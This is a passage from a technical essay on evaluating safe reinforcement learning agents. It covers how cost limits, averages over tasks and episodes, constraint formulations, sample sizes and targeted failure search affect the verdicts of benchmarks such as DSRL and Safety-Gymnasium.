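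On CarGoal1, the stricter limit alone would have raised the score from 0.33 to 1.13, changing the verdict from safe to unsafe. The new runs account for the rest of the rise, to 1.54. The pattern is the same on CarRun, except that the new runs contribute more.

The SwimmerVelocity results show why comparing the raw scores can mislead. BC-All's score fell from 4.72 to 2.98 even though the limit became more than three times stricter, because its average cost fell from about 162 to about 30 for reasons unrelated to the limit. Someone who did not know how BC-All works might conclude that it had adapted to the stricter limit.

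BC-All passes seven of DSRL's 38 tasks, with scores of 0.33 or higher. Limits of 10 and 5 would multiply those scores by 3.43, and any score above 0.29 would then fail. BC-All would therefore lose all seven passes without behaving any differently.

The conversion also works in reverse. Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024) propose LSPC in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. LSPC learns a low-cost policy from the recorded data, then looks for reward among actions that this policy would be likely to choose. It is trained for low cost in general, not for a particular limit. In the results of Keswani and colleagues, LSPC passes 15 of 26 tasks under limits of 10 and 5. Its highest normalised cost is 3.36, on CarButton1, which corresponds to 0.98 under DSRL's limits, so LSPC would pass all 26 tasks there with the same average costs.

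A strict limit can make a comparison more informative. Keswani and colleagues tested four ways of sampling FOCAL's candidate actions on CarGoal1. Three used a fixed amount of randomness and scored 1.63, 1.36 and 1.43. The fourth reduced the randomness when the robot was close to a violation, and scored 0.80 with almost the same reward. Under DSRL's limits, the same average costs would give scores of 0.48, 0.40, 0.42 and 0.23. All four would have passed, so a table listing only passes and failures would not have shown that the fourth roughly halved the cost.

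### Algorithms that use the limit

If an algorithm receives the limit during training or as an input, a new limit may change its behaviour, so the harmonic mean cannot be used to separate the two causes. BCQ-Lag, which adjusts a penalty on cost to meet the limit, went from 0.78 to 2.76 on CarGoal1. If its behaviour had not changed, it would have scored 2.67. The two figures are close, which suggests that the stricter limit did little to restrain it. The match could also be a coincidence, since DSRL's mean does not show BCQ-Lag's cost under each of the three limits.

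Two verdicts changed in the opposite direction, from unsafe to safe, both for CDT. Its normalised cost fell from 1.16 to 0.45 on BallRun and from 2.41 to 0.77 on the driving task MediumDense. The BallRun score of 1.16 is a mean over DSRL's limits of 10, 20 and 40, so CDT must have exceeded at least one of them. CDT takes the desired cost as an input, and with a limit of 5 its average cost on BallRun was 2.25. Its normalised reward there fell only from 0.39 to 0.32.

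Zheng and colleagues also ran several algorithms under three limits in three environments. Most of the algorithms with an expected-cost constraint were highly sensitive to the limit, and in some cases a lower limit led to a higher final cost, so tightening the limit could make an agent less safe. The finding comes from only three environments and supports the paper's own algorithm, FISOR, which is trained without a limit. FISOR uses the data to estimate which states still allow the agent to avoid every future violation. It trains the agent to seek reward in those states and to minimise violations in all others.

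*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation for the results of sequence models such as CDT. These models learn how to act under a given cost budget from recorded episodes that used about that much. If few episodes have a cost near the limit, the model has little to imitate at that limit. The paper's algorithm, B2R, discards episodes that exceed the limit and relabels the rest as if they had started with the full budget. With a limit of 20, an episode that cost 5 gets a remaining budget of 20 at the start and 15 at the end. The model can then learn from every compliant episode, not just the few that cost close to 20.

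The limit can also decide which algorithm wins. On AntRun, where a four-legged robot runs under a safety constraint, CDT has a reward of 0.72 and a cost of 0.91 under DSRL's limits, so it passes. Under the limit of 5, its cost is 1.88, so it fails, and FISOR has the highest reward among the safe agents, at 0.45. FISOR would also pass under DSRL's limits, since its average cost is about 0.15 per episode, but it would rank behind CDT. A reader needs both tables to see that a user who can tolerate a cost of 20 should choose a different algorithm from one who can tolerate only 5.

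### Passing without doing the task

CPQ passes on AntCircle without doing the task, as it does on AntVelocity. Its normalised reward and normalised cost on AntCircle are 0.00 in both sets of scores.

Under limits of 10 and 5, CPQ passes 13 tasks, which ranks it first among the five older algorithms by number of safe verdicts. However, its normalised reward is 0.08 or less on all 13 tasks, and slightly negative on all nine driving tasks.

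Ranking the safe agents by reward does not solve the problem if none of them does the task. On CarButton1 in the comparison by Keswani and colleagues, only FISOR and FOCAL pass, with rewards of −0.02 and −0.01. FOCAL therefore ranks first, although its return is below the lowest reference return and it breaks the safety rule several times per episode, for an average cost of 7.2.

Benchmark designers can fairly answer that they print reward next to cost so that readers will notice agents that meet the cost limit but earn little reward. A parked robot can also reasonably be called safe if parking harms nobody. That defence is weaker for a car that stops in a motorway lane, which may still pass if the cost function doesn't penalise stopping. A simple remedy would be to require a minimum reward for a pass, such as the reward of an agent that imitates only the compliant episodes.

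### Using up the allowance

Among agents that do the task, the ranking favours those that use more of their allowance whenever extra cost buys reward. The driving task MediumMean, with its limit of 5, is an example from the table of Keswani and colleagues:

| Algorithm | Normalised reward | Normalised cost | Average cost per episode | Rank among safe agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 0.90 | 1.21 | 6.1 | excluded |
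| FOCAL | 0.65 | 0.94 | 4.7 | first |
| FISOR | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.4 | second |

With a cost limit of 5, FOCAL ranks above FISOR despite having nearly twelve times the cost, while LSPC is excluded because its cost, 1.4 higher than FOCAL's, is over the limit. This ranking suits only a user who would accept an average cost of up to 5 and no more. A user who cared about every violation might well prefer FISOR, and one who would accept an average cost of 7 would prefer LSPC.

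The incentive affects how researchers design algorithms. When a recorded action already looks safe, FOCAL's training objective contains no term for reducing the estimated hazard further, because Keswani and colleagues expect that such a term could sacrifice performance. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build the allowance into every decision. Their method, CAPS, trains several policies with different trade-offs between reward and cost. At each step it considers the action that each policy proposes and keeps those that satisfy:

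cost so far + estimated future cost ≤ κ

CAPS rules out actions that would push the total cost over the limit, counting the cost so far and the estimated future cost. The estimate assumes that the agent acts as cautiously as possible after the action. CAPS then takes the remaining action with the highest estimated reward, or the action with the lowest estimated cost if none remain. For example, suppose a robot has incurred a cost of 10, and a shortcut through a hazard zone has an estimated future cost of 25. The total would be 35, so CAPS may take the shortcut under a limit of 40 but not under a limit of 20. It may take another shortcut later in the same episode if a cautious finish would still keep the total within the limit.

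This suits costs that simply add up, such as the battery power a crop-spraying drone uses, an example from Chemingui and colleagues. It makes less sense when each unit of cost is a near miss with a pedestrian.

The method also leaves little margin for chance increases in cost. Chemingui and colleagues prove that if the cost estimates are exact and the limit κ is achievable from the start, the expected cost of a T-step episode is at most κ + Tε. Here ε is the most by which chance can change the lowest achievable future cost in a single step. In a deterministic environment, ε is zero and the bound equals the limit. With κ = 20, T = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 70, or 3.5 times the limit.

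Su and colleagues argue that aiming for the edge of what is allowed makes an agent less reliable. In a simplified driving example, they rewarded higher speeds and assigned a cost to speeds above 10. A policy trained only on episodes at the boundary kept overcorrecting and often broke the speed limit, whereas B2R also learned from slower episodes and kept a margin below the limit. One simplified example is weak evidence, but the problem is plausible wherever control is imprecise, because an agent that aims at exactly 10 will sometimes reach 10.5.

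Some tasks allow a high reward at low cost. In the comparison by Keswani and colleagues, the safe agent with the highest reward has a cost of 0.00 on HopperVelocity, CarRun and three of the four Circle tasks. The incentive to use the cost allowance matters only where the hazard lies between the agent and the reward.

### Counts and averages over tasks

Papers often summarise a score table by counting tasks. Chemingui and colleagues report that their main version of CAPS is safe on 34 of DSRL's 38 tasks and has the highest reward on 18 of those. Su and colleagues report that B2R is safe on 35 of 38. Both counts compare well with those of CDT and BCQ-Lag, but BC-Safe, which only imitates compliant episodes, is a fairer baseline. By the scores of Liu and colleagues, BC-Safe is safe on 31 of 38. (Their preprint describes its cost as below the threshold "across all tasks", but the preprint's own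 table contradicts this.) CAPS and B2R are therefore safe on three or four more tasks than simple filtering, and their main contribution may be the extra reward.

A count gives every failure the same weight, so BC-Safe's cost of 1.07 on SwimmerVelocity lowers its total by one, as does its cost of 3.38 on CarCircle2. Reducing the CarCircle2 cost to 1.01 would not improve the count, and raising the cost on every safe task to 0.99 would not lower it. CAPS's count of 34 also does not show how narrowly it passed those tasks or how far it exceeded the limit on the other four.

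Counts from different papers may also cover different tasks. FISOR and FOCAL are each safe on all 26 tasks in their main tables, and their limits are stricter than DSRL's, which makes the result more impressive. These counts are not directly comparable with 34 of 38, because both tables leave out 12 of DSRL's tasks, including CarCircle1 and CarCircle2, on which all seven of DSRL's original algorithms fail. The published counts don't show how FISOR or FOCAL would do on the omitted tasks.

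Averages over tasks have a different weakness, since a low cost on one task can make up for a high cost on another. BC-Safe scores between 0.14 and 0.40 on eight of the nine driving tasks and 3.25 on the other, HardSparse. The main table of the preprint by Liu and colleagues shows three representative driving tasks, including HardSparse, and gives BC-Safe an average of 1.20, which is unsafe. The appendix table covers all nine and gives the same agents an average of 0.58, which is safe. A reader can't tell from either average that the agents are well under the limit on eight tasks and far over it on one.

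An average can also exceed one even when most tasks are passes. CDT is safe on five of the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks in DSRL, but its average there is 1.04, mainly because it scores 1.78 on AntCircle. More extreme scores distort the average further. Under the stricter limit, BCQ-Lag averages 11.38 on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but would average 5.67 without its score of 57.06 on HalfCheetahVelocity.

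## Mathematics and sampling: what an average says about rare violations

An average over episodes can hide one bad episode, just as an average over tasks can hide one bad task. Consider two imaginary agents under a cost limit of 25, in episodes of 1,000 steps where every unsafe step costs 1. Agent A spends 24 steps in a hazard zone in every episode. Agent B avoids hazard zones in 99 episodes out of 100, but in the remaining one it enters a zone at the start and stays there until the end, for a cost of 1,000.

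Agent A: average cost = 24, so N = 24 / 25 = 0.96

Agent B: average cost = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so N = 10 / 25 = 0.40

Both agents pass, and B scores much better. Over 1,000 episodes, B spends about 10,000 steps in hazard zones and A about 24,000, so the ranking is right if only the total matters. It is wrong if the robot can withstand a zone's heat for 30 steps per trip but not for 1,000, because A would then never break down, while B would break down about once in every hundred trips.

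### What the average guarantees

The average does put a ceiling on how often expensive episodes can happen. The ceiling comes from Markov's inequality, a basic result of probability theory. Choose a cost level a. Every episode that costs at least a contributes at least a to the average, in proportion to its probability, and every other episode contributes zero or more because no cost is negative. Therefore:

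E[C] ≥ a × P(C ≥ a)

Now divide by a, and write the level as a multiple of the limit, a = mκ:

P(C ≥ mκ) ≤ E[C] / (mκ) = N / m

For agent B, a cost of 1,000 is 40 times the limit, so m is 40 and the ceiling is 0.40/40, or 1%. B has such an episode exactly 1% of the time, so the average alone cannot give a lower ceiling. More generally, an agent that has a cost of mκ in a share N/m of its episodes, and zero in the rest, has a normalised cost of N and reaches the ceiling.

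| Cost of the episode | Ceiling on the share of such episodes, any passing agent | Ceiling if N = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 26 or more (over the limit) | 96% | 38% |
| 50 or more | 50% | 20% |
| 250 or more | 10% | 4% |
| 1,000 (every step unsafe) | 2.5% | 1% |

An agent that incurs a cost of 26 in 24 out of 25 episodes, and zero in the other, has an average cost of 24.96. It counts as safe even though it exceeds the limit in 96% of its episodes.

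Still, the guarantee holds for every possible pattern of costs, and it becomes useful when the score is low. With m = 1, the share of episodes that reach the limit can be no higher than the normalised cost. If an agent's true score is 0.03, at most 3% of its episodes reach the limit.

A benchmark could tighten this bound by also publishing the standard deviation of the cost across single episodes. If the average cost is μ and the standard deviation is σ, Cantelli's inequality limits the probability of a cost of μ + t or more to σ² / (σ² + t²). For an agent with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, the probability of a 1,000-cost episode is then at most about 1 in 39,000, compared with 1 in 100 from the average alone. For agent B, which has the same average but a standard deviation of 99.5, the bound is still 1 in 100. Keswani and colleagues report the spread between training runs,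 which cannot be used as σ because it doesn't measure the variation between episodes.

### Constraints on bad episodes

A designer who cares about bad episodes can write a constraint that accounts for them. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines seven common ways to state a safety constraint. Some limit an expected value, and others limit a probability. Four alternatives to the expected-cost constraint are relevant here.

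A chance constraint limits how often an episode may exceed the limit, with δ as the tolerated probability:

P(C > κ) ≤ δ

An almost-sure constraint sets that probability to zero:

P(C ≤ κ) = 1

A state-wise constraint tolerates no unsafe step at all:

P(c_t = 0 at every step t) = 1

A constraint on conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is not among the survey's seven, applies the limit to the average cost of the worst share α of episodes:

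CVaR_α(C) ≤ κ

With α = 100% this is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks it approaches the cost of the worst episode. The two agents fare as follows with κ = 25:

| Requirement | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 25 | met (24) | met (10) |
| At most 5% of episodes over 25 | met (0%) | met (1%) |
| At most 0.1% of episodes over 25 | met (0%) | broken (1%) |
| CVaR of the worst 5% at most 25 | met (24) | broken (200) |
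| Every episode at most 25 (almost-sure) | met | broken |
| At most 5% of episodes with any unsafe step | broken (100%) | met (1%) |
| No unsafe step ever (state-wise) | broken | broken |

Among the worst 5% of B's episodes, a fifth cost 1,000 and the rest cost nothing, so B's CVaR is 200. B would meet a CVaR limit of 25 only if the designer averaged over at least the worst 40% of episodes.

Most rows of the table favour A, but the sixth favours B. It uses what the survey calls a joint chance constraint, which limits the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in an episode. If the first unsafe step does all the harm, as with a broken vase, A does harm in every episode and B in one out of a hundred. So none of these constraints is right for every task, and a designer has to know which events matter before choosing one.

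The survey's "state constraint" is a limit on the expected discounted number of visits to unsafe states. Despite its name, it is an average-cost constraint, and both agents satisfy it if the limit is 25. It rules out every unsafe state only when the limit is zero.

### Which constraint implies which

Suppose all the constraints use the same non-negative costs, the same undiscounted sum and the same limit κ. An agent with no unsafe steps has a cost of zero in every episode, so the state-wise constraint implies the almost-sure one. If every episode stays within κ, the average of the worst share α does too, so the almost-sure constraint implies the CVaR constraint for any α. The CVaR constraint implies the expected-cost constraint, because the overall average cannot exceed the average of the worst episodes. It also implies the chance constraint with δ = α, because if a share α or more of episodes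 went over κ, the worst share α would all be over κ, and so would their average.

None of these implications holds in reverse. Agent B meets the expected-cost constraint but breaks the almost-sure one, and agent A meets the almost-sure constraint but breaks the state-wise one. Neither the chance constraint nor the expected-cost constraint implies the other. An agent with a cost of 1,000 in 4% of its episodes and zero in the rest satisfies a 5% chance constraint, but its average cost of 40 breaks the expected-cost constraint. The agent with a cost of 26 in most episodes has an acceptable average but fails any reasonable chance constraint.

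A much lower limit on the average can guarantee a stricter requirement. By Markov's inequality, an average of at most δκ ensures that no more than a share δ of episodes reach κ. It also ensures a CVaR of at most κ for α = δ, since the worst episodes cannot contribute more than the whole average. To guarantee either at the 5% level with κ = 25, the average would have to be at most 1.25, a normalised cost of 0.05.

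In the survey, Wachi and colleagues prove a similar result for unsafe states. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so:

P(any unsafe step) ≤ sum over steps of P(unsafe at that step) = E[number of unsafe steps]

They conclude that a limit on the undiscounted expected number of unsafe steps is a "conservative approximation" of a joint chance constraint with the same threshold. However, the threshold is a probability in the chance constraint and a number of steps in the expected-value limit, so the result is useful in practice only for thresholds below 1. A limit of 0.05 unsafe steps per episode ensures that at most 5% of episodes contain one, whereas a limit of 25, or any of DSRL's limits, does not limit that percentage. Even below 1, the approximation can be very strict. It would reject agent B, which averages 10 unsafe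 steps per episode, although only 1% of B's episodes contain any.

The survey also uses the remaining budget to connect limits on a whole episode with limits on single steps. Without discounting, the budget starts at κ and shrinks by the cost of each step, so an episode stays within κ exactly when no step costs more than the budget that remains. A robot with a limit of 25 may take 25 unsafe steps at any time, but a 26th breaks the rule. For expected costs, the survey compares the average cost of a step with the average remaining budget. Agent B satisfies this version at every step because, averaged over all episodes, each step costs 0.01 and the remaining budget falls from 25 to 15. In the one bad episode, however, the actual budget runs out after 25 steps and B continues for another 975.

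*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) lists the expected number of unsafe states among the constraints that convert into an almost-sure rule for each step. The later survey converts it only into a rule on each step's expected cost, which is easier to defend because an almost-sure rule on actual costs depends on which episodes can happen, not on how likely they are. Such a rule would treat B the same way whether the bad episode came once in 100 or once in 10, although the expected number of unsafe steps would rise from 10 to 100 and cross the limit.

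Other ways to split a budget over steps are stricter than the budget. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proves that if each step stays within its own limit, and those limits add up to the budget, every episode stays within the budget. His controller sets each step's limit at roughly the remaining budget divided by the remaining number of steps, tightens it further in dense traffic, and replaces any action whose predicted cost exceeds it. The guarantee assumes that an acceptable replacement always exists, and it depends on the accuracy of the cost predictions. With graded costs, such as closeness to other cars, the agent still has some choice of actions. If each step cost either 0 or 1, the limit for a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps would start at 0.025, and the controller would forbid every unsafe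 step until the last few of the episode.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that its algorithm is safe with high probability in every episode of learning. Here "safe" means that the expected cost of each policy stays within the limit. "High probability" refers to the chance that the sampled models of the environment include one close enough to the real one, not to how often episodes go wrong. A policy that behaved like agent B would therefore satisfy the guarantee.

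The survey notes that almost-sure constraints, the strictest kind, usually reduce reward, and that the right choice of constraint depends on how much safety the problem requires. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues point out that meeting a constraint "on average" does not fit the engineers' purpose for a Mars rover, where one failure can end the mission. An average constraint may be enough for a warehouse robot that wears out its wheels. Stricter constraints are also harder to check, since no finite number of test episodes can prove that a failure never happens.

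### What sixty episodes can detect

So far N has been the true average, but evaluators have to estimate it from a sample. In DSRL, the sample for each limit is 60 episodes, 20 from each of three training runs. The calculations in this part assume that episodes are independent and equally likely to go wrong.

There is a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) that 60 episodes of agent B include no bad one, in which case the evaluation misses B's failure. A third agent incurs a cost of 1,000 in 3% of its episodes and nothing otherwise. Its average cost is 30 and its true normalised cost is 1.2, so it should fail the test.

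| Bad episodes among the 60 | Measured normalised cost | Verdict | Chance for agent B (true N = 0.40) | Chance for the third agent (true N = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | safe | 55% | 16% |
| 1 | 0.67 | safe | 33% | 30% |
| 2 or more | 1.33 or more | unsafe | 12% | 54% |

The third agent passes about 46% of the time. B fails 12% of the time, although its true average is well within the limit. A single bad episode raises B's measured score from 0.00 to 0.67, so no measured score can be close to its true score of 0.40.

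Adding episodes lowers the third agent's chance of passing only slowly. It would still pass about 37% of the time with 180 episodes under one limit, about 15% with 1,000, and about 5% with 3,000.

A sample with no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate. If the rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures in n episodes would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on p with 95% confidence, which is close to 3/n for large n. For 60 episodes without a failure, the bound is 4.9%. If each failure has a cost of 1,000, a rate of 4.9% means a normalised cost of about 1.9, so an agent with a printed score of 0.00 could still be well over the limit.

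Sixty episodes are enough to estimate the average well when costs vary little. If the standard deviation between episodes is 10, the standard error of the average is about 1.3, or 0.05 on the normalised scale. Agent A would score 0.96 in every evaluation. But an evaluator who has seen 60 clean episodes cannot tell whether the agent has steady costs or is like B, because the sample's standard deviation would be zero in both cases.

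Stricter claims need far larger samples. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes, an evaluator needs about 30,000 episodes without a failure. If one episode fails, the evaluator needs about 47,000 episodes in total, with no second failure.

A simulator can run 30,000 episodes in a few hours or less. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that runs tasks like those of Safety-Gymnasium on graphics processors. On three shared tasks, Safety-Gymnasium levelled off at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second, while CRAX reached about a million on two of them. At 1,000 steps each, 30,000 episodes would take between 25 minutes and three hours at Safety-Gymnasium's speeds and about half a minute at a million steps per second, not counting any extra time the policy needs to choose its actions. Simulated tests therefore use the usual handful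 of episodes more out of habit than necessity. On a physical robot, 30,000 one-minute episodes would take 500 hours, and any failure would happen in the real world.

### Three training runs

Sixty episodes from three training runs are not 60 independent draws. Each run produces a different policy, and a policy that has learned to cut through a hazard zone may do so in most of its 20 episodes. If an algorithm produces such a policy in one training run out of ten, there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that three runs produce none, and testing each policy for more episodes would not change that. After three good runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of bad runs is 63%, and it takes 29 good runs to bring the bound below 10%.

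Someone about to deploy a particular trained policy needs many episodes of that policy, and can ignore how other training runs turned out. Comparing algorithms in a benchmark table requires many training runs of each algorithm.

Keswani and colleagues print spreads beside their scores, which give some of the information that the average leaves out. Suppose three scores have mean x and standard deviation s. Their maximum is smallest when two of them tie for highest, when it equals x + s/√3, so at least one run must have scored that much or more.

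FISOR scores 0.97 ± 0.59 on Walker2dVelocity and counts as safe. By this formula, at least one of its three runs scored 1.3 or higher. The published figures fit either two runs at about 1.3 and one at 0.3, or one run at about 1.65 and two at 0.6, so a reader cannot tell whether one policy failed or two.

FOCAL's normalised cost on CarGoal2 is 0.65 ± 1.10. Since costs cannot be negative, a spread this wide around that mean is possible only if one of the three runs accounts for nearly all the cost. That run must have scored about 1.9, an average cost of 19 against a limit of 10, while the other two scored close to zero. LSPC's 0.62 ± 1.07 on SwimmerVelocity and 0.45 ± 0.78 on HopperVelocity likewise imply one run at about 1.9 and one at about 1.35, respectively, with almost no cost in the others. All three results count as safe because their means are below one.

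FOCAL counts as safe on all 26 tasks, but the formula shows that on at least four of them (CarButton2, CarGoal2, HardSparse and HardMean) one or more of its training runs ended above the limit. The same is true of FISOR on two tasks, CarGoal1 and Walker2dVelocity, though this count is less certain because the doubts about the spreads printed for BCQ-Lag may also apply to FISOR. These results are consistent with the benchmark's rule, which applies to the average over runs. But a user who trains FOCAL once on CarGoal2 may well get a policy that exceeds the limit, even though the table lists FOCAL as safe on that task.

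Even when scores vary little between training runs, they may not show whether the mean cost is below the limit. If the scores follow a normal distribution, three runs give a 95% confidence interval of the mean plus or minus 2.48 standard deviations. FOCAL's 0.94 ± 0.04 on MediumMean has one of the narrowest spreads among scores near the limit, but its interval runs from 0.84 to 1.04, which extends above the limit of 1.

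Tomilin and colleagues used the speed of CRAX to study how many runs are enough. They trained each of eight algorithms with 20 seeds on each of the benchmark's eight easiest tasks, for 500 million steps per run. They measured the half-width of the 95% confidence interval as a percentage of the mean, and averaged it over algorithms and over both reward and cost.

| Seeds | Half-width of the interval | Range for a measured score of 0.80 |
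|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% | 0.08 to 1.52 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.48 to 1.12 |
| 5 | 22% | 0.62 to 0.98 |

With three seeds, the true average behind a measured score of 0.80 could be above or below the limit. With five, the interval around 0.80 lies just below the limit, but the interval around 0.90 would still include it. Beyond five seeds the interval narrows slowly. Tomilin and colleagues used ten for their main results, which gives an interval half-width of about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest, where some runs never learn anything useful.

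The figures come from online algorithms and mix reward with cost, so they are only a rough guide to the uncertainty of a cost score in DSRL. They may also understate that uncertainty. On two tasks, Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results and later ones did not, which a reader could not have known from the three-seed interval alone.

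Extra seeds do not solve the problem of rare episodes either. Tomilin and colleagues average the final policy's cost over 128 evaluation episodes. A single policy like agent B would complete 128 episodes without a failure 28% of the time.

### Searching for failures

An evaluator can use a smaller sample by deliberately testing situations where failures are likely. Suppose agent B fails whenever the simulator starts it between two hazard zones and never fails otherwise, and that 1% of layouts are of this type. In random testing, about 99% of episodes would use layouts where B never fails. An evaluator who knew which layouts were dangerous could draw half of the test layouts from that group and half from the rest.

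The raw failure rate in such a test would be about 50%, which says nothing about ordinary use, so the evaluator has to correct for the selection. If p(x) is the probability of layout x in the benchmark and q(x) its probability in the test, each episode receives the weight p(x)/q(x):

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum over failed episodes of p(x)/q(x)

Statisticians call this importance sampling. In the example, dangerous layouts are 50 times as common in the test as in the benchmark, so each failure counts as 0.02. Sixty episodes would contain about 30 failures, which gives an estimated failure rate of 30 × 0.02 / 60 = 1%. The estimate is correct on average as long as the test gives some probability to every layout where the agent can fail. Weighting each episode's cost in the same way gives an estimate of the average cost, and so of the normalised cost, under the benchmark's conditions.

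Targeted testing saves more episodes as failures become rarer. In this example, 60 targeted episodes give an estimate with a standard error of about 13% of the true rate. Random sampling would need nearly 6,000 episodes to reach the same precision. If the dangerous layouts were 1 in 10,000, random sampling would need about 600,000 episodes, while the targeted test would still need only 60.

An evaluator who has never seen an agent fail has no examples to guide the search for failures. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) proposes learning from weaker versions of the agent, such as those from earlier in its training, which fail more frequently, often for related reasons. The method trains a predictor on their failures and uses it to choose difficult starting conditions for the final agent. In tests on a simulated humanoid and on simulated driving, it found failures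 and estimated their rate several orders of magnitude faster than random sampling. The paper also reports that for some agents, random testing could miss failures even with as much computation as the training had used.

Later research applied the idea to larger systems. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, trained the surrounding traffic to make dangerous manoeuvres when these were most likely to expose a weakness in the car under test, ignoring the long stretches of driving in which nothing relevant happens. They report evaluation between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing, with the estimates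 again corrected for the selection.

A search can prove that a failure exists, but not that there are none. If agent B also failed in a way that its weaker versions never did, a predictor trained on those versions would direct the tests elsewhere. Including some ordinary random episodes in the test gives limited protection against this. If 30 of 60 episodes are random and none of those 30 contains a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate of unforeseen failures is 9.5%, which is higher than if all 60 had been random and free of failures.

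## Measurements of single episodes and states: what agents that pass on average do

Some papers report both the average cost and the share of episodes that exceed the limit. In two of them, agents whose average cost was just below the limit exceeded it in 36% and 47% of test episodes. Most of these papers propose stricter algorithms, so their results also give some evidence of what stricter training achieves and how much it reduces reward.

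### Half the states above the threshold

In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, an early example, Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) objected that an agent can satisfy a constraint averaged over starting states while being unsafe from some of them, and that the user has no way to find out which. They tested this on two Safety Gym tasks, Point-Button and Car-Goal, limiting unsafe steps to 10%. In a 1,000-step episode, that is a cost of 100, four times the limit that Ray and colleagues chose for the same benchmark.

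Ma and colleagues call an episode dangerous if more than 10% of its steps are unsafe. They tested each trained algorithm 100 times and counted the dangerous episodes. In the next table, the normalised cost is the average share of unsafe steps divided by 10%. FAC is the new algorithm, and the other three constrain the expected cost.

| Task | Algorithm | Return | Normalised cost | Dangerous episodes in 100 |
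|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Button | CPO | 25.7 | 1.32 | 73 |
| Point-Button | TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 | 1.05 | 52 |
| Point-Button | PPO-Lagrangian | 20.5 | 1.11 | 66 |
| Point-Button | FAC | 17.1 | 0.64 | 3 |
| Car-Goal | CPO | 18.6 | 1.67 | 77 |
| Car-Goal | TRPO-Lagrangian | 12.5 | 1.23 | 69 |
| Car-Goal | PPO-Lagrangian | 11.0 | 0.98 | 47 |
| Car-Goal | FAC | 7.5 | 0.61 | 8 |

PPO-Lagrangian on Car-Goal is the only pass by an older algorithm, and 47 of its 100 test episodes were dangerous. The 95% confidence interval for the share of dangerous episodes is about 37% to 57%. The agent's average normalised cost of 0.98 comes from the last round of training, not from these tests, so the average over the 100 episodes may not be exactly 0.98.

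Ma and colleagues also plotted the estimated discounted future cost from each state in a batch during training on Point-Button. For TRPO-Lagrangian, the distribution was roughly symmetric and peaked at the threshold, so about half of the states had estimated costs above it, even though the average satisfied the constraint.

This result is not very surprising, because a Lagrangian method keeps adjusting its penalty to the average cost, so the average tends to settle at the limit. If costs are symmetric around the average, half of them are then above the limit. The same should happen with any algorithm that uses its whole allowance on such a task. Also, a state is above the threshold when a neural network estimates that the agent will probably break the rule too often later, even if the robot is not breaking it in that state.

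FAC applies the limit to each starting state separately:

expected discounted cost from s ≤ d, for every starting state s where some policy can achieve this

The final condition is necessary because in some states no policy can satisfy the constraint. Ma and colleagues call these states infeasible and give the example of a car that can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second it needs 40 metres to stop, so if an obstacle is 30 metres ahead, no policy can avoid a collision. FAC trains an additional network that sets a separate penalty for each state. In an infeasible state the penalty keeps growing because the cost never falls to the limit, so a very large penalty indicates that the state is infeasible.

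Ma and colleagues call this "statewise" safety, but a state-wise constraint usually allows no unsafe step. FAC's constraint is weaker because it averages over everything that can happen after the starting state. An episode can begin in a good state and still turn out dangerous, as 3% and 8% of FAC's test episodes did.

FAC's average cost was also much lower than that of the other algorithms, which alone would reduce the number of dangerous episodes. The comparison does not include an older algorithm with a limit of 6%, so it cannot separate the effect of the per-state constraint from that of a tighter limit on average cost.

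### Episodes with no violation at all

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, count an episode as safe only if its cost is zero. They accept a positive limit for soft constraints, such as a robot's use of battery power. They argue that no collision is acceptable for a robot near people, and that a positive limit in that case confuses the problem statement with a setting that researchers tune to get good results.

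They add two measures to average reward and average cost. The safety probability is the share of episodes with no violation. The safe reward is the average return after setting the return of every episode with a violation to zero:

safe reward = (1/n) × sum of the returns of the episodes with zero cost

An agent gets no credit on this measure for reward it earns by cutting through hazard zones, or for staying still.

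Wagner and colleagues compared their algorithm with ten others on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs each. All ten had a target cost of zero, and the results cover the last 50 episodes of training. The next table shows some of the average costs divided by 25, Safety-Gymnasium's usual limit. The last column is the average cost divided by the share of episodes with a violation.

| Algorithm and task | Average cost | Cost / 25 | Episodes with a violation | Average cost of those episodes |
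|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian, HopperVelocity | 2.9 | 0.12 | 42% | 7 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, SwimmerVelocity | 6.3 | 0.25 | 67% | 9 |
| CPO, PointGoal2 | 9.3 | 0.37 | 14% | 66 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal2 | 17 | 0.68 | 21% | 81 |
| SB-TRPO, PointGoal2 | 18 | 0.72 | 32% | 56 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, CarCircle2 | 18 | 0.72 | 19% | 95 |

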